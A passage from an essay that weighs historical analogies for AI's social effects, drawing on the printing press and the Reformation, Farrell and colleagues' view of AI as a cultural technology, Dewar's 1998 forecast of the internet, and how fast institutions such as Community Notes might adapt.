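Their own historical example is a good test of the distinction. They call identical copies a structural consequence of the printing press, and the division of the Catholic Church a contingent one because it depended on translations into everyday languages and on protection by local princes.

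The earlier comparison of societies supports them on the second point, since some societies printed for centuries without such a split and others split without having the printing press.

Qadri and colleagues overstate the first point when they write of "perfectly identical texts" and say that print permanently eliminated the errors of hand-copying. Even Eisenstein, whom they cite, made a weaker claim.

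The word "contingent" is also ambiguous, because it covers both outcomes that depend on circumstances and outcomes that somebody could have changed by choosing differently. The Church's division clearly depended on circumstances, such as the number of princes in the Holy Roman Empire, which Leo X could not reduce. By the time Luther wrote his theses, most of the conditions that made a lasting split possible were already in place, and no single ruler or printer could have removed them.

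A technology can also make an outcome much more likely even if that outcome is contingent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lasting split in the Empire had a 20 percent chance without the press and a 60 percent chance with it, while in Japan after 1614 the chance was 2 percent either way. Print would then have tripled the risk in the Empire and made no difference in Japan. Rubin's comparison of cities is consistent with a substantial effect of this sort. Robert Kingdon, reviewing Eisenstein's book, summarized it as arguing that "in an important sense, print caused the Reformation."

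If the split was contingent, a forecaster needs to ask whether the conditions that made the press divisive have counterparts today. Rival governments and political movements could each protect and promote their own chatbots, as princes protected printers. So far most people use the products of a few companies, but that may not last. The Empire's printers also served one church for decades before Luther.

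### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) would make the reference class much wider. It groups large models with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy as well as with writing and print. It argues that all of these turn more information than anyone could handle into a simplified version that people can use. For example, a price lets a buyer act without knowing how the product was made, and a census category lets an official plan for people they will never meet. A language model similarly condenses a large part of what people have written into a usable form.

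Every such summary leaves something out, and Farrell and colleagues see this as a reason to expect convergence. A model trained to do well on average is less accurate about what was rare in its training text than about what was common. If people increasingly learn about the world from such models, unusual views and local knowledge could fade. Farrell and colleagues compare this to the sociologist Max Weber's fear that bureaucracy would make life uniform. They contrast it with John Stuart Mill's hope that trade would expose people to other ways of living and make them less inclined to fight. They also suggest that designers could build many models with different perspectives and have them debate one another. They do not predict which outcome will occur.

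Treating AI as a cultural technology does improve the list of historical cases, because it brings in technologies that changed little. Farrell and colleagues note that a new cultural technology can have limited effects, and they give Wikipedia as a possible example. But the list would also include markets and bureaucracies, which are even harder to code than printing because nobody could say when a market came into wide use, or which groups to compare before and after.

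One of the paper's main claims has held up poorly. The paper argues that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, that making them larger won't change this, and that AI systems able to find things out for themselves were still far from matching people. Two months after it appeared, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models that had discovered new algorithms, including a way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps. Such a system adds to what people know as well as summarizing it. But the argument about uniformity doesn't depend on the claim about agents, because a person who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal still gets an answer shaped by what was common in its training.

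### A forecast from 1998

We can also check the method on a technology whose later history we know. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, Dewar (1998) used Eisenstein's account of the press to forecast the internet's effects. Dewar, who worked at RAND, spent four weeks on the project and called it "speculation of the highest order." He argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium, that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium, and that no change in between had been as dramatic. He concluded that the internet's effects should be as profound as the press's. He also expected unintended consequences to dominate and the full effects to take decades to appear.

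His specific forecasts are the easiest to judge:

| Forecast in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Half of American households will have a computer by 2010, and 30 percent will be online | About 77 percent had a computer and 71 percent were online, according to Census Bureau surveys |
| Large groups will write constantly updated, linked reference works | Wikipedia opened in 2001 |
| Copyright "will not work on networked computers" | Piracy spread, but copyright survived and streaming companies built large businesses on licenses |

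The household figures were too low, but this is a minor fault because they were deliberately conservative. The forecast about reference works is impressive. Dewar reached it by asking what readers' corrections had done for printed books, and what would happen if anyone could make corrections instantly. On copyright, he followed the writer John Perry Barlow, who thought protection would come more from encryption and ethics than from law. He was partly right about technology but wrong about law; in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

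His broader predictions of profound changes and unintended consequences are harder to judge, because almost any history of the internet would include both. His forecast that people would need decades to see the effects clearly has held up, since researchers still disagree about whether social media polarized Americans.

Dewar's weakest argument was that governments should leave the internet unregulated because the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most. He repeated the claim that the number of Chinese characters made large-scale printing impractical, but Chinese printers had managed it for centuries with woodblocks. England still licensed books when Newton published the *Principia* in 1687. Control of printing was weakest in the Holy Roman Empire, which had the worst of the religious wars. China has since censored its internet heavily but has also built some of the world's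 largest internet companies.

Others at the time reached the opposite conclusion without comparing the internet to the printing press. The Irish Times' *The more the internet changes, the more it stays the same* looks back at a 1999 article in which Andrew Shapiro warned that digital technology could eliminate personal privacy without careful regulation, and that repressive regimes might use the internet. Both warnings look better today than the advice to leave the internet alone.

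Dewar quoted Eisenstein's view that print had both inflamed religious bigotry and encouraged tolerance. He also listed spam, harassment, deliberate provocation and automated propaganda among the problems already visible online, but he treated them as a digression and made no forecast about political division.

Dewar also missed how concentrated the internet would become. He mentioned that amateurs could buy radio transmitters in the 1920s, and that limited frequencies and government regulation had kept amateur radio from becoming a mass medium. The internet had no shortage of frequencies, so he expected it to stay many-to-many. Almost anyone can publish online, but a few companies decide which posts most people see. The history of the printing press alone gave him no reason to expect this, but someone who had also studied how radio passed from amateurs to networks, and had asked whether anything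 besides frequencies could concentrate an audience, might have considered the possibility.

One forecast can't show how well historical analogy works in general, but Dewar did best when he followed a particular mechanism from one technology to the next and worst when he drew a lesson from the fate of whole countries. When Dewar and Ang later returned to the comparison in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, they still found Eisenstein useful but stressed how difficult it is to make policy under serious uncertainty.

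### Will institutions adapt faster this time?

Historical lags are a doubtful guide to AI for two reasons. Chatbots came into wide use within four years, and AI may help people build the institutions that respond to it. To see how much that help could matter, we can divide a lag into stages:

new lag = waiting for a reason to act + (drafting time ÷ speed-up) + bargaining + winning trust

Suppose an institution normally takes 12 years to establish, with 5 years of waiting, 1 of drafting rules, 3 of bargaining and 3 of winning trust. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the total falls to 11.1 years. If a crisis removes the waiting, as public ridicule did for the Royal Society's journal, the total falls to 7. AI could therefore shorten this delay more by quickly causing a crisis than by helping people write rules.

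Community Notes is a small example. In 2025 X began to let AI programs propose notes, which they can do within minutes of a post. The programs can't rate notes, and X still publishes a note only after people with opposing viewpoints have rated it helpful. If X let AI rate notes too, the process would be faster, but it would lose the human agreement that made the notes credible.

Farrell and Shalizi reach a similar conclusion about government offices. They expect language models to be very good at translating between departments' jargon and at combining information scattered across an organization. Models could also summarize thousands of public comments, though they are likely to miss the rare comment that raises a new problem. But much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure, such as civilian needs and war production, and faster computing can't determine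 which goals people should want. Officials will also try to manipulate the new systems. Chinese provincial officials have long adjusted their statistics to please their superiors, and could learn to write reports that get favorable assessments from a language model.

Rapid change can also leave an institution out of date by the time it works. Fact-checkers who label public posts, for example, can't label a false answer in a private chat. Wikipedia's sourcing rule has lasted longer, perhaps because it defines what counts as support for a claim, however the claim reaches the reader. Farrell and colleagues point out that institutions such as peer review and libel law needed sustained work by people inside and outside the trade.

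AI companies can correct some errors faster than early printers could. A sixteenth-century printer who found a mistake could issue a list of errata and hope that buyers saw it. An AI company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions for every user at once, although retraining a leading model takes much longer. Changing those instructions can also spread an error just as quickly, as xAI's changes to Grok did in 2025.
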